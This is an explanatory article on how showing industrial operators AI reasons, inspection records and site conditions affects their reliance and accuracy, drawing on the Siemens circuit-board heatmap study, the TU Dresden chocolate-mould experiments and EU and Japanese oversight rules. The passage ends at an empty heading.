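# Showing AI reasons, inspection records and site conditions to industrial operators: what it does to their decisions

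## What operators are shown, and how to tell whether it helps

Factories, refineries and maintenance teams increasingly use AI systems that recommend a decision about one item at a time, such as whether a circuit board is defective or a pump needs service now, and leave the decision to a person. The screen often also shows information meant to help the person judge the recommendation. At a refinery, for example, a model might mark a length of pipe in red, estimate its wall thickness at 4.1 mm and recommend measuring it this week. Beside the flag, a bar chart ranks the readings that lowered the estimate most, with flow velocity at the top. A table below shows earlier inspections, with a thickness of 5.0 mm in March and 5.2 mm a year before that, and a clamp fitted in 2023. Another panel shows the weather, four days of rain and salt wind off the sea. The engineer can send someone to measure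 the pipe, which costs money and may require a scaffold, or leave it until the next scheduled inspection.

The flag is the AI recommendation. Everything beside it counts here as an explanation display, although strictly only the bar chart explains the model. The bar chart is a reason display because it shows what the model relied on. Its bars show feature weights, numbers that give the contribution of each input to the recommendation. Other reason displays use decision rules, written rationales or heatmaps (coloured overlays marking the parts of an image that most affected the output). The table is the inspection record, which shows what people found when they last looked at the pipe and what they repaired. The weather panel holds contextual data, which describe the conditions in which the pipe is working.

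These differences matter most when the recommendation is wrong. Suppose the flow meter has failed and reads too high. The model computes both the estimate and the bars from that false reading, so the bar chart will show high flow velocity as a sensible reason for the estimate. An engineer who knows that this line runs slowly can catch the fault from the chart, but a newcomer will probably find the chart convincing. The inspection record does not depend on the meter, and a jump in wall loss from 0.2 mm in one year to 0.9 mm in a few months should raise doubt. That doubt can also be mistaken, because corrosion does sometimes speed up between inspections, and detecting this is a large part of the model's purpose. The weather is new evidence only if the model has not already used it. Otherwise, an engineer who adjusts the estimate for rain counts the rain twice.

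### Why plants install such displays

The figures on that screen are invented, but the task is real. It is one of the five use cases in the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), a Japanese guideline for owners of petroleum and chemical plants and the companies that sell them AI. A model predicts the current thickness of a pipe's wall from the pipe's material, its contents, and their flow rate, velocity and pressure. A maintenance engineer compares the prediction with a threshold, looks at other sensor data and decides whether to have the wall measured. The instrument maker Yokogawa Electric built such a system for the piping at the top of a distillation column. Its engineers trained the model on two years of measurements at 20 locations, and the system shows the operator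 the estimated thinning in real time.

Plants want such systems partly because fixed inspection schedules send people to pipes that are still sound and can miss a pipe that corrodes quickly between two visits. The ministries also point to ageing facilities and a shortage of safety personnel. That shortage helps explain why an alert without a reason is seldom enough. The council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) includes an abnormality-detection system from Chiyoda Corporation and Seibu Oil whose functional requirements include identifying the reason for an abnormality. Previously, finding the cause of an alarm depended heavily on experienced operators. Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC built a system that grades corrosion in photographs of piping as A (respond), B (follow up) or C (no problem). It stores the images and grades, so that engineers can follow a pipe over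 time and younger inspectors can consult output based on older inspectors' judgements.

The companies expected these benefits, but the summary gives no measurements of operators' decisions. Also, if a display is meant to make up for missing experience, the people who use it most will be the least able to notice when a displayed reason is bad.

The Japanese guideline nevertheless gives the human reviewer a good deal of credit. It grades how strictly developers must guard against dangerous misjudgements by the AI, on a scale of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and the grade depends both on the harm an error could do and on how far a person stands between the output and the plant. Take an error that could cause a minor injury or direct damage of less than 10 million yen:

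- Where the output goes straight into operation or maintenance, the quick table does not suffice and the plant must carry out a full safety-integrity assessment.
- Where the model makes a judgement and a person confirms it, the grade is 0.2.
- Where the model only supplies information for a person's own judgement, the grade is 0.1.

Pipe-wall prediction is in the last and most lenient class, but a system that screens pipe photographs is not, because no engineer looks at the photographs the model marks as clear. For errors that could kill someone, the quick table makes no allowance for human review, and the full assessment is required whatever the person's role.

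So the lower grade rests on the assumption that an engineer who looks at a wrong prediction has a fair chance of rejecting it. That assumption is reasonable in a guideline about software quality, but it is also an empirical claim about people, and a display may raise or lower that chance.

### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

The human-oversight article of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page as amended in July 2026, requires developers of high-risk systems to design them, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly with the tools available, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to rely, or over-rely,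 on the output automatically. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) is a legal analysis of the Act's unusual inclusion of this bias.

Showing operators the AI's reasons is an obvious way to meet the part of Article 14 about interpretation. It may not help overseers watch for automation bias, which the article also covers, because a persuasive reason may strengthen that bias. Article 14 sets no numerical test for this and does not require a display to make decisions more accurate.

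The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it, so the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The amendment also took machinery out of the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Developers also lack most of the technical standards that would explain how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, one harmonised standard had been published, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

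Many industrial displays will fall outside the duty. The amended Act excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of quality control, performance optimisation or convenience, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists an example from the Commission's draft guidelines that is close to the refinery screen: a predictive-maintenance tool for gas pipelines is not high-risk if the existing safety systems keep working independently. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the same draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect a system's classification, because the law already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A human reviewer lowers the grade in the Japanese scheme, whereas the European one requires the developer to provide for the reviewer. Neither scheme establishes whether the reviewer catches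 errors, which has to be determined by measuring what people do.

### Trust, reliance and three comparisons

Trust is the operator's stated or felt confidence in the AI, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the operator follows the AI's recommendation or overrules it. The two can differ, since an inspector may praise a heatmap but make the same decisions as before, or distrust the system but follow it anyway at the end of a long shift. Researchers do not always distinguish the terms. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a chatbot and a dashboard in industrial tasks, measured "intended reliance", or participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later decisions. This measure is useful, but it is much closer to trust than to reliance.

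Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means overruling a correct one. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns against inferring either from only how often people agree with the AI. People who accept everything a very accurate AI proposes will do well without showing that they can tell its good advice from its bad.

If an engineer already thought a pipe was thin before the model flagged it, their agreement with the flag is not evidence about reliance either way. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore has people decide first, then shows them the AI's advice and lets them revise. It counts only the cases where the first decision and the advice differ. If the person was right and the AI wrong, keeping the first decision is correct self-reliance and changing it is overreliance. If the person was wrong and the AI right, changing is correct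 reliance on the AI and keeping the first decision is underreliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also starts from such disagreements, and computes overreliance as the share of wrong recommendations to which people switch and underreliance as the share of correct ones to which they do not. This method isolates the influence of the advice well, but on many real industrial screens the flag is there from the start, and making people commit to a decision before seeing it may change how they treat it.

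Where an experiment does not collect first decisions, it has to find the effect of a display by comparing groups or conditions. Three comparisons are available to it, and they do not answer the same question:

- **Person alone.** If engineers with the full display do better than engineers with no AI, the package as a whole is worth something. The gain may come entirely from the recommendation, in which case the reasons beside it are decoration.
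- **AI alone.** If the engineers with the display do worse than the model would have done unaided, then on average their interventions subtract accuracy. There may still be grounds for keeping them, legal ones included, but better average accuracy is not among them.
- **Person with unexplained AI.** This is the black-box condition, in which people see the same recommendations without the reasons. It is the only one of the three that isolates what the reasons add, and it is the comparison behind the Siemens experiment on heatmaps for circuit-board inspectors.

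To test the effect of inspection records or contextual data such as weather, the control group sees the recommendation without that information. Another group, shown the records without any AI, would also be informative because a plant could choose that option.

### Accuracy and agreement

For a yes-or-no decision three numbers describe everything that matters. Let p be the share of recommendations that are correct, a the share of correct recommendations that the operator follows, and r the share of wrong recommendations that the operator overrules. Overreliance is then 1 − r and underreliance 1 − a. The operator ends up right either by following a correct recommendation or by overruling a wrong one, so

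accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

The operator agrees with the AI by following a correct recommendation or by following a wrong one, so

agreement = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − r)

The first formula works only for yes-or-no decisions, where overruling a wrong answer always gives the right one. The Mitsubishi Chemical system has three corrosion grades, so an inspector could reject a wrong C, choose B, and still be wrong because the correct grade was A.

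Now take a model that is right nine times in ten, so that p = 0.90. Without reasons, operators follow 95% of its correct recommendations (a = 0.95) and overrule 40% of its wrong ones (r = 0.40). With reasons they follow 97% of the correct ones (a = 0.97) but overrule only 22% of the wrong ones (r = 0.22). The numbers are made up for illustration. Over 1,000 recommendations they come to this:

| Of 1,000 recommendations | Without reasons | With reasons |
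|---|---|---|
| Correct and followed | 855 | 873 |
| Correct but overruled | 45 | 27 |
| Wrong and overruled | 40 | 22 |
| Wrong but followed | 60 | 78 |
| Operator's decision is right | 895 (89.5%) | 895 (89.5%) |
| Operator agrees with the AI | 915 (91.5%) | 951 (95.1%) |

When shown the reasons, operators accept 18 more correct recommendations and 18 more wrong ones, so their accuracy does not change. Their agreement with the AI rises by 3.6 percentage points, and a plant that tracked only "operator acceptance" would count the display as a success. With or without the reasons, operators are slightly less accurate than the AI alone, which would score 90%.

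The operators' overrulings explain that half-point. In a yes-or-no task, a person improves on the AI only if more than half of their overrulings are right. When operators weren't shown the AI's reasons, they overruled 85 recommendations and were right in 40 of those cases, or 47%. When they were shown reasons, they overruled 49 and were right in 22, or 45%. With reasons, they intervened less often and, if anything, were slightly worse at choosing when to do so.

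The formulas also give the range of accuracy possible at a given rate of agreement. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and that people follow 66.7% of the time. They score 100% if they reject only wrong recommendations and 33.3% if they reject only correct ones. By the same reasoning, operators in the table above who agree 91.5% of the time could reach at most 98.5% accuracy, and those who agree 95.1% of the time could reach at most 94.9%. Once agreement exceeds the AI's own accuracy, a display that raises it further lowers the best accuracy the pair can achieve, even if, as here, their actual accuracy does not change. With p = 0.90, operators who agree with the AI less than 80% of the time cannot beat it, however well they choose which recommendations to reject.

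Rising agreement with the AI is not necessarily bad. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) sets out to separate reliance from the quality of decisions, which the literature often conflates. The most important result for interpreting experiments is in an earlier version, *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, which shows that following the AI more raises people's expected accuracy even when they cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, operators who follow 80% of its recommendations at random score 74%, and those who follow 95% at random score 86%. That 12-point gain may be valuable to a plant. But the operators have learned nothing about when the AI fails, they are still less accurate than the AI alone, and telling them to follow it more often might have achieved the same gain as any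 display. Schoeffer et al. also point out that two interventions can raise accuracy by the same amount even when one makes people follow the AI more and the other makes them follow it less.

For this reason a and r need separate reporting. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* gives some signs of excessive reliance, two of which can be checked with figures like those in the table. The first is an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy, which both groups show (91.5% and 95.1% against 90%). The second is a higher acceptance rate for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, which neither group shows. Even with reasons, operators followed 78% of the wrong recommendations and 97% of the correct ones, so they could still partly tell them apart. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) splits the operators' shortfall in two by comparing them with an ideal decision-maker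 who follows the AI equally often but makes the best use of the available information in each case. The gap between the operators and this benchmark comes from failing to distinguish good advice from bad, and the remaining gap between the benchmark and the best attainable score comes from following the AI too much or too little. This is fairer than the 94.9% ceiling, which assumes that the screen holds enough information to expose every error the operators could have caught.

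Plain accuracy can also be seriously misleading in inspection work, because defects are rare. If 50 boards in 1,000 are defective, an inspector who passes every board is 95% accurate but catches no defects. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good items passed and the share of defective items caught, gives this inspector 50%. It corrects for rarity but not for how much harm each kind of error does. In the pipe-wall case, the Japanese ministries treat the two directions of error as separate requirements. A prediction that is too thick can delay maintenance until the pipe leaks, while one that is too thin wastes an inspection. If the 18 extra wrong recommendations that operators accepted were all to leave a pipe alone, and the 18 rescued ones only spared the crew some needless trips, accuracy would be the same in both columns of the table, but the plant that showed operators the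 reasons would be more dangerous.

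## Heatmaps for circuit-board inspectors at Siemens

In the summer of 2021, employees of a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, judged photographs of printed circuit boards with an AI quality score. About half also saw a heatmap. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) compared the two groups' decisions in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. Since everyone saw the same score, any difference should come from the heatmap.

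The 56 participants were manufacturing employees, quality engineers and team leaders, the entire workforce available on one shift. After exclusions, 48 remained, with an average of 13.8 years' working experience. Of these, 22 saw only the score and 26 also saw the heatmap. Each inspected the same 200 images in random order, 50 for each of four types of board. Seven boards of each type, 28 in all, had missing, wrong or faulty components. The inspectors had 35 minutes to approve or reject all the boards, about ten seconds per image, and could consult a picture of a faultless board.

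The score ran from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The researchers told the inspectors that a score below 90 suggested a higher chance of a defect and that the algorithm could make mistakes, but did not say how often it made them. With 90 as the cutoff, the algorithm was right on 195 of the 200 boards. It raised three false alarms and missed two defects.

### How an anomaly heatmap works

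The algorithm needs no examples of defects. Siemens supplied another 200 photographs, all of faultless boards, and the algorithm measures how closely a new photograph resembles them. Its yardstick is the structural similarity index, a standard measure in computer vision. For two matching patches of image, x and y, the usual form of the index is

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

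Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is the variance of its brightness, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. Identical patches score 1. If a component is missing, the light and dark areas of the two patches no longer line up, which lowers the covariance and the index. Senoner and colleagues rescaled the index to run from 0 to 100 and treated any score under 90 as a recommendation to reject.

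The heatmap makes the same kind of comparison location by location. A half-transparent layer over the photograph colours pixels blue where they closely resemble those of a faultless board, and yellow, orange or red where they differ strongly. The map shows where a board looks unusual but does not identify the defect, so a speck of dust can light up just as a missing resistor does. It does show detail that a single score can hide. A small fault may appear as a bright spot even when the whole board scores above 90.

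*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) criticises industrial papers for showing heatmaps that highlight the right region without checking whether the highlighted pixels drive the model's output. This criticism matters less at Siemens than for heatmaps that explain neural networks, because the Siemens score and heatmap both measure distance from a faultless board.

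### What the inspectors did with it

The inspectors with heatmaps did better on both of the study's main measures. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 3.3 to 12.0 percentage points for balanced accuracy and 3.6 to 18.4 points for the share of defects caught. It is therefore fairly certain that the heatmaps helped, but uncertain by how much. The last two rows of the table convert the published averages into boards per inspector.

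| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Defects missed, of 28 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Good boards rejected, of 172 | 8.3 | under 1 | 3 |

Experienced inspectors who saw the AI's score without a heatmap missed more defects and scrapped more good boards than the factory would have by following the score alone. Heatmaps raised inspectors' balanced accuracy by 7.7 points, from 7.0 points below the AI's to 0.7 points above it.

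In *Augmented intelligence*, a World Economic Forum article, Senoner and Feuerriegel (2023) emphasized that last step and wrote that the inspectors with heatmaps outperformed the AI. On balanced accuracy, 19 of the 26 inspectors (73.1%) did. But the average margin was small, and it came from good boards that the AI would have rejected. As a group, the inspectors were only as good as the AI at catching defects. The averages imply that they reached that level by correcting nearly all of the AI's errors while each approving about two defective boards that the AI had rightly flagged.

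The formula accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r shows where the improvement came from. The AI was right on 97.5% of the boards, so p = 0.975. Inspectors with only the score followed 93.5% of its correct recommendations and overruled 86.4% of its wrong ones. With heatmaps the figures were 98.6% and 96.9%. Plain accuracy is then

- score only: 0.975 × 0.935 + 0.025 × 0.864 = 93.3%
- score and heatmap: 0.975 × 0.986 + 0.025 × 0.969 = 98.6%

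About 5.0 of the 5.2 points come from inspectors following more correct recommendations. On average, an inspector with heatmaps followed correct recommendations on ten more boards than an inspector without them, and overruled wrong recommendations on 0.5 more boards.

The heatmap seems to have helped inspectors tell good advice from bad. Greater obedience would explain the results on the ten boards, but it would also have made inspectors accept more wrong recommendations, and they accepted fewer. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because all the wrong recommendations were on the same five boards. On those boards, the 22 inspectors without heatmaps followed the AI's error in 15 of 110 decisions, and the 26 with heatmaps did so in 4 of 130.

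Telling inspectors how accurate the algorithm was might have produced much of the gain without a heatmap. Inspectors who do not know how good an algorithm is have some reason to second-guess it, and no group saw the score together with a statement that the algorithm was right 97.5% of the time. Such a group would have shown how much of the improvement in a required a heatmap. That group would probably not have matched the improvement in r.

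The heatmap did not slow the work. The average inspector took 5.01 seconds per board without it and 4.88 seconds with it, a difference well within chance. This comparison leaves out six people who ran out of time, five of whom had no heatmap. That may hint that the heatmap helps slow inspectors, but six people are too few to show it. Results also varied less between inspectors in the heatmap group, which matters to a plant that wants the same standard from everyone on a shift.

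The heatmaps barely changed how much inspectors said they could trust the system. Inspectors who saw only the score gave an average trust rating of 4.86 out of 7, and those who also saw heatmaps gave 5.04. A plant that judged the heatmaps by this rating would have missed nearly all of their effect.

### The same comparison with radiologists

In early 2024 Senoner and colleagues ran a parallel experiment online with 113 radiologists in the United States. Each judged whether a lung lesion was visible in each of 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. All the radiologists saw an AI score on the same scale as at Siemens, and 52 also saw a heatmap.

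This heatmap worked differently. A method called Grad-CAM marked the regions that contributed most to the "lung lesion" output of a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It did not compare the X-ray with one of a healthy chest, and the radiologists had no reference image. Healthy chests differ from one another far more than faultless circuit boards do.

The radiologists' balanced accuracy was 79.1% without heatmaps and 83.8% with them, a gain of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The AI alone scored 82.2%. The radiologists behaved differently from the Siemens inspectors, although the scores followed a similar pattern, with a somewhat smaller gain that took people from below the AI to just above it. For the radiologists, p, the share of images the AI got right, is 0.90 (45 of 50).

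| | Inspectors, score only | Inspectors, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed (a) | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong recommendations overruled (r) | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Plain accuracy | 93.3% | 98.6% | 70.9% | 79.0% |
| Agreement with the AI | 91.5% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 78.8% |
| Share of overrulings that were right | 25% | 64% | 19% | 24% |

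The first two rows are published results, and the rest are calculated from them using the formulas for accuracy and agreement. Both a and r rose at Siemens, but among the radiologists a rose and r fell. The radiologists gained 8.7 points of plain accuracy by following more correct recommendations and lost 0.7 by accepting more wrong ones. One would expect this if the heatmap had mainly made them more willing to agree with the AI. Their accuracy still rose overall because, when they disagreed with the AI, it was right far more often than they were.

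The fall in r is uncertain because it again rests on five images, and Senoner and colleagues give no significance test for it. Still, the radiologists' results don't support their prediction that heatmaps would make experts more likely to overrule wrong recommendations.

Plain accuracy is also a harsh measure for radiologists, because it counts false alarms and missed lesions equally. Radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, while the AI found 71.4%. But they also raised false alarms on about 14 of the 43 healthy chests without heatmaps and about 10 with them, compared with 3 for the AI. A false alarm may lead to a further scan, whereas a missed lesion can delay treatment for cancer, so radiologists have good reason to flag some chests that the AI clears. Heatmaps reduced their false alarms by about four per 50 images but didn't help them find more lesions, whereas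 at Siemens heatmaps helped inspectors with both kinds of error.

### People who had never inspected a board

A third experiment repeated the circuit-board task with people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Senoner and colleagues expected non-experts to benefit less from the heatmaps because they lack the domain knowledge to check them. Of the 861 people who started, 430 remained after drop-outs and exclusions. This experiment also included a group without AI, which the researchers had left out at Siemens to keep the two main groups as large as possible.

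Balanced accuracy was 72.4% with no AI, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the score and heatmap. The score added 9.0 percentage points and the heatmap another 6.3 (calculated before rounding), a little less than the 7.7 it added at Siemens. The share of defects caught rose from 53.6% with no AI to 66.4% with the score and 77.7% with the score and heatmap. As at Siemens, people with heatmaps followed correct recommendations more often than people with only the score (95.2% against 92.9%) and overruled wrong ones more often (79.1% against 65.8%).

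This replication is good evidence that the Siemens result was not just chance in a sample of 48 people. Senoner and colleagues argue that heatmaps work because they let experts test the AI against what they know. The online participants knew nothing about these boards, but they could still check whether the coloured spot matched the same spot on the reference picture. The inspectors at Siemens may have done much the same. Expertise still made a large difference to performance, however. Even with heatmaps, the non-experts stayed 8 points below the AI alone, so a plant staffed with such people would have done better to automate the decision.

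### How far the Siemens result carries

Most of the study's tests are one-sided, meaning they can detect an effect only in the direction the researchers predicted. This halves the P-value when the effect is in that direction. It makes little difference to the conclusions here, because the regressions behind the two main results are two-sided (P = 0.001 for balanced accuracy and 0.004 for defects caught), and the one-sided values for following correct advice (0.011) and overruling wrong advice (0.007) would stay below 0.05 if doubled.

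The small sample is a more serious problem. The effect survives when excluded participants are put back, but one person can change it by more than a point. Under rules fixed in advance, Senoner and colleagues excluded anyone who ran out of time, approved every board or scored more than three standard deviations below their group's average. The last rule removed one inspector, who was in the heatmap group. If only that inspector is put back, the gain in balanced accuracy falls from 7.7 to 6.3 points, and the gain in defects caught is 8.6 points and no longer statistically significant. With all 56 participants included, both gains are significant, at 8.1 and 11.6 points.

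Defects were also far more common than in real work, at 14% of the images in both main experiments. The researchers acknowledge this but say it probably mattered little, because both groups saw the same images. That answers the concern that the comparison was unfair, but it doesn't show that the gain would be as large on a real line. If 5 boards in 1,000 were defective and the algorithm kept its error rates, it would flag about 22 of the 1,000, and 17 of those would be sound. In the experiment, 26 of its 29 flags were right. Inspectors who see so many false alarms may start to dismiss the flags, and it is unclear whether a heatmap would stop them. The gap between experimental and real rates is even wider in medicine, where about one chest X-ray in 500 shows a lung nodule.

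Another limitation is that both experiments used one kind of task and one kind of display. The researchers respond that such inspection is representative of much real work and that other heatmap algorithms give similar results. To support the second claim, they used two other algorithms to produce heatmaps for X-rays that the AI had flagged. The new heatmaps correlated with the original ones at 0.92 and 0.63 on average. Nobody made decisions with the new heatmaps, and the comparison did not cover circuit boards.

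Circuit boards are close to an ideal case for a heatmap because every good board of a type looks the same, the fault is in one place, and the inspector can check that place immediately. The researchers also did not vary where the highlights fell, whereas *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) did so to study misplaced highlights.

Heatmaps at another plant may be much worse than those at Siemens, where every image came from the same controlled set. Lighting is one reason. According to *SuperAD* (2025), one established method lost 51.1% of its score for locating defects under mixed lighting on MVTec AD 2, a benchmark of industrial objects photographed under several lighting conditions. Newer methods are less affected. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested two versions of one newer method and found that underexposure lowered their scores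 on a similar measure by 3 and 5 points, while overexposure made little difference. Another lighting change lowered one version's score by 9 points.

The Siemens result is favourable compared with other research. The systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* covers 68 user studies of similar heatmaps and finds that they can improve performance, but quite often have no effect or even make it worse. Benefits were rarer in tasks about the image itself, such as finding a defect, than in tasks about the AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), a medical imaging study, adding explanations to an AI's recommendations did not improve accuracy. Participants accepted or rejected the alignment of two images, and they were right 55% of the time alone, 71% with a recommendation and 68% with a recommendation and explanations.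 They nevertheless rated the version with explanations as more trustworthy and helpful.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), the nearest follow-up to the Siemens study, measured only participants' impressions. It showed 128 people online seven AI visualisations, including a heatmap from the Siemens study, with and without a written explanation by a language model. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and perceived trust by 0.26. The gain in understanding was largest for the circuit board, at 0.53 points. Participants did not inspect any boards, so the study cannot show whether the text would help someone find a defect. The text for the circuit board also told them that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which gave them a reason to trust the system even if they did not understand the heatmap.

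## Wrongly placed highlights in a simulated chocolate factory

A highlight can mark the wrong place even when the AI is right about the item. Often one program classifies the image and another draws the highlight, so either can fail while the other works. The risk was smaller at Siemens, where the score and the heatmap came from one comparison. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues applied two highlighting methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI, to one neural network and asked people to classify images from the highlighted areas alone. Grad-CAM's areas were easy to interpret for landscapes and indoor scenes but not for objects, and the reverse was true of XRAI's.

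For *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Romy Müller, David Reindel and Yannick Stadtfeld ran two experiments at TU Dresden to test how a misplaced highlight affects an inspector. In Experiment 1, thirty people from the university's participant pool, aged 25 on average, inspected photographs of a chocolate mould that held 81 bars in three rows. In each photograph, either every bar was sound or one had a small fault, such as an air bubble, a hair or a fracture. Participants first saw the AI's verdict, "faulty" or "okay", for a second and a half. The mould then appeared, and they had five seconds to pass or discard it.

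Every participant completed two blocks of trials. In one, the black-box condition, they saw only the verdict, and in the other a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". Half the participants did the block with boxes first. The researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes by hand, without using an AI, so that they could fix how often each kind of error occurred. They did not tell participants how reliable the system was.

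### Five kinds of trial

| Trial type | Mould | AI's verdict | Box | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | One fault | Faulty | On the fault | 46.7% |
| Misplaced highlight | One fault | Faulty | On a sound bar | 10% |
| Miss | One fault | Okay | None | 10% |
| False alarm | No fault | Faulty | On a sound bar | 10% |
| Correct rejection | No fault | Okay | None | 23.3% |

In a misplaced-highlight trial, the verdict is correct but the reason shown for it is wrong. The researchers count these trials as system errors, which puts the system's reliability at 70%. The verdict was still right in 80% of trials, so a participant who repeated it without looking at the chocolate would have been wrong in 20%.

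In the block without boxes, a "misplaced highlight" trial looked exactly like a correct detection, so any difference between the two types in that block is noise. The researchers kept the label so that they could compare each trial with one that was identical except for the box.

### Errors with and without boxes

The researchers designed Experiment 2 to fix some weaknesses in Experiment 1. The lighting on the mould had been uneven, and some faults had been far easier to see than others. Participants got 4.1% of the trials with air bubbles wrong, but 45.3% of those with fractures. For Experiment 2, the researchers copied a single bar into all 81 positions and used only fractures. They also raised the number of trials per block from 90 to 150, which gave each participant 15 misplaced boxes instead of nine.

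The second sample was 30 people from the same pool who had not taken part in Experiment 1. They were 20 women and 10 men aged 18 to 45, with an average age of 25.3. The researchers replaced four other participants because one had judged the AI instead of the chocolate, one fell asleep, and two could not see the fractures.

| Share of wrong decisions | Exp. 1, verdict only | Exp. 1, with boxes | Exp. 2, verdict only | Exp. 2, with boxes |
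|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Misplaced highlight | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Miss | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| False alarm | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Correct rejection | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

A box on the fault nearly eliminated errors in Experiment 2. A box in the wrong place led participants to pass more than half of the faulty moulds, even though they had just seen the AI correctly classify those moulds as faulty. Both effects were statistically significant in both experiments, but the differences for misses, false alarms and correct rejections were not.

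The harm from a misplaced box is underreliance. Participants overruled correct recommendations because the reasons shown for them looked bad, though following every recommendation on these trials would have produced no errors. In Experiment 2, the overall share of correct recommendations that participants followed (a) rose from 76% to 91% with boxes, while the share of wrong ones they overruled (r) changed little, from 74% to 71%. Both rates are calculated from the table and the trial counts. A plant that tracked only a and r would conclude that the boxes worked well and would miss that acceptance of correct recommendations with a misplaced box had fallen from 71% to 46%.

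Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld point out that participants with boxes did about as badly after a misplaced box as after a miss (54.1% and 50.9% errors in Experiment 2). Without boxes, people who were told "faulty" overlooked fewer faults than people who were told "okay". The misplaced box removed the benefit of that warning, so participants would have done better on these moulds with no box.

### Where people looked

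Eye tracking showed that participants spent less time looking at the rest of the mould when the box was misplaced than in the matching trials without a box (0.7 seconds instead of 1.2 in Experiment 1, and 1.6 instead of 2.6 in Experiment 2). They also looked at the real fault less often, in 75.5% of trials instead of 85.8% in Experiment 1, and in 53.6% instead of 74.9% in Experiment 2.

This narrower search accounts for most of the additional errors. In Experiment 1, the share of trials in which participants never looked at the fault rose by 10.3 percentage points, and errors rose by 10.2. In Experiment 2, the increases were 21.3 and 24.8 points. Because these figures are averages over all participants, they do not prove that both increases came from the same trials, but their similarity makes it unlikely that many of the additional errors came from people seeing the fault and then dismissing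 it.

The problem could not be detected from decision times. With a misplaced box, participants took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.6 in Experiment 1 and 2.9 instead of 3.1 in Experiment 2. The times were similar because participants spent time on the box that they would otherwise have spent searching.

Participants seem to have checked the box, found a sound bar in it, and concluded that the AI was wrong about the whole mould. When the AI has raised a false alarm, this shortcut gives the right answer and saves time. Decisions on false alarms in Experiment 2 took 3.1 seconds instead of 4.1, with no more errors. But an inspector who finds a sound bar in the box cannot tell a false alarm from a misplaced highlight without searching the other 80 bars. The two were equally common in these experiments, so a box around a sound bar left a 50% chance of a fault elsewhere, which was too high to justify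 ending the search. At a plant where false alarms greatly outnumber misplaced highlights, the shortcut would usually be right.

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld suggest that people drew this conclusion because they may not have known that a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation. If an AI said that a photograph showed a dog but highlighted the grass, people would still know there was a dog because they could see it. Finding a hairline fracture among 81 bars takes more effort, so participants may simply have judged the AI by the evidence it offered. Training might help if they lacked knowledge, but better highlights are the more promising remedy if they were saving effort. The eye movements do not show which explanation is right, but they do show that few participants gave up searching altogether. Search times varied gradually from person to person.

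Incorrect explanations also cause harm in other tasks. *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), an online experiment with 160 participants, found that incorrect explanations given with correct AI advice worsened the joint performance of person and AI and left people with a poorer understanding of how to do the task afterwards. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) studied 85 healthcare practitioners reading chest X-rays and found that an explanation's usefulness depended on how factually correct it was and on how well this matched the correctness of the advice.

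### How many boxes can be wrong

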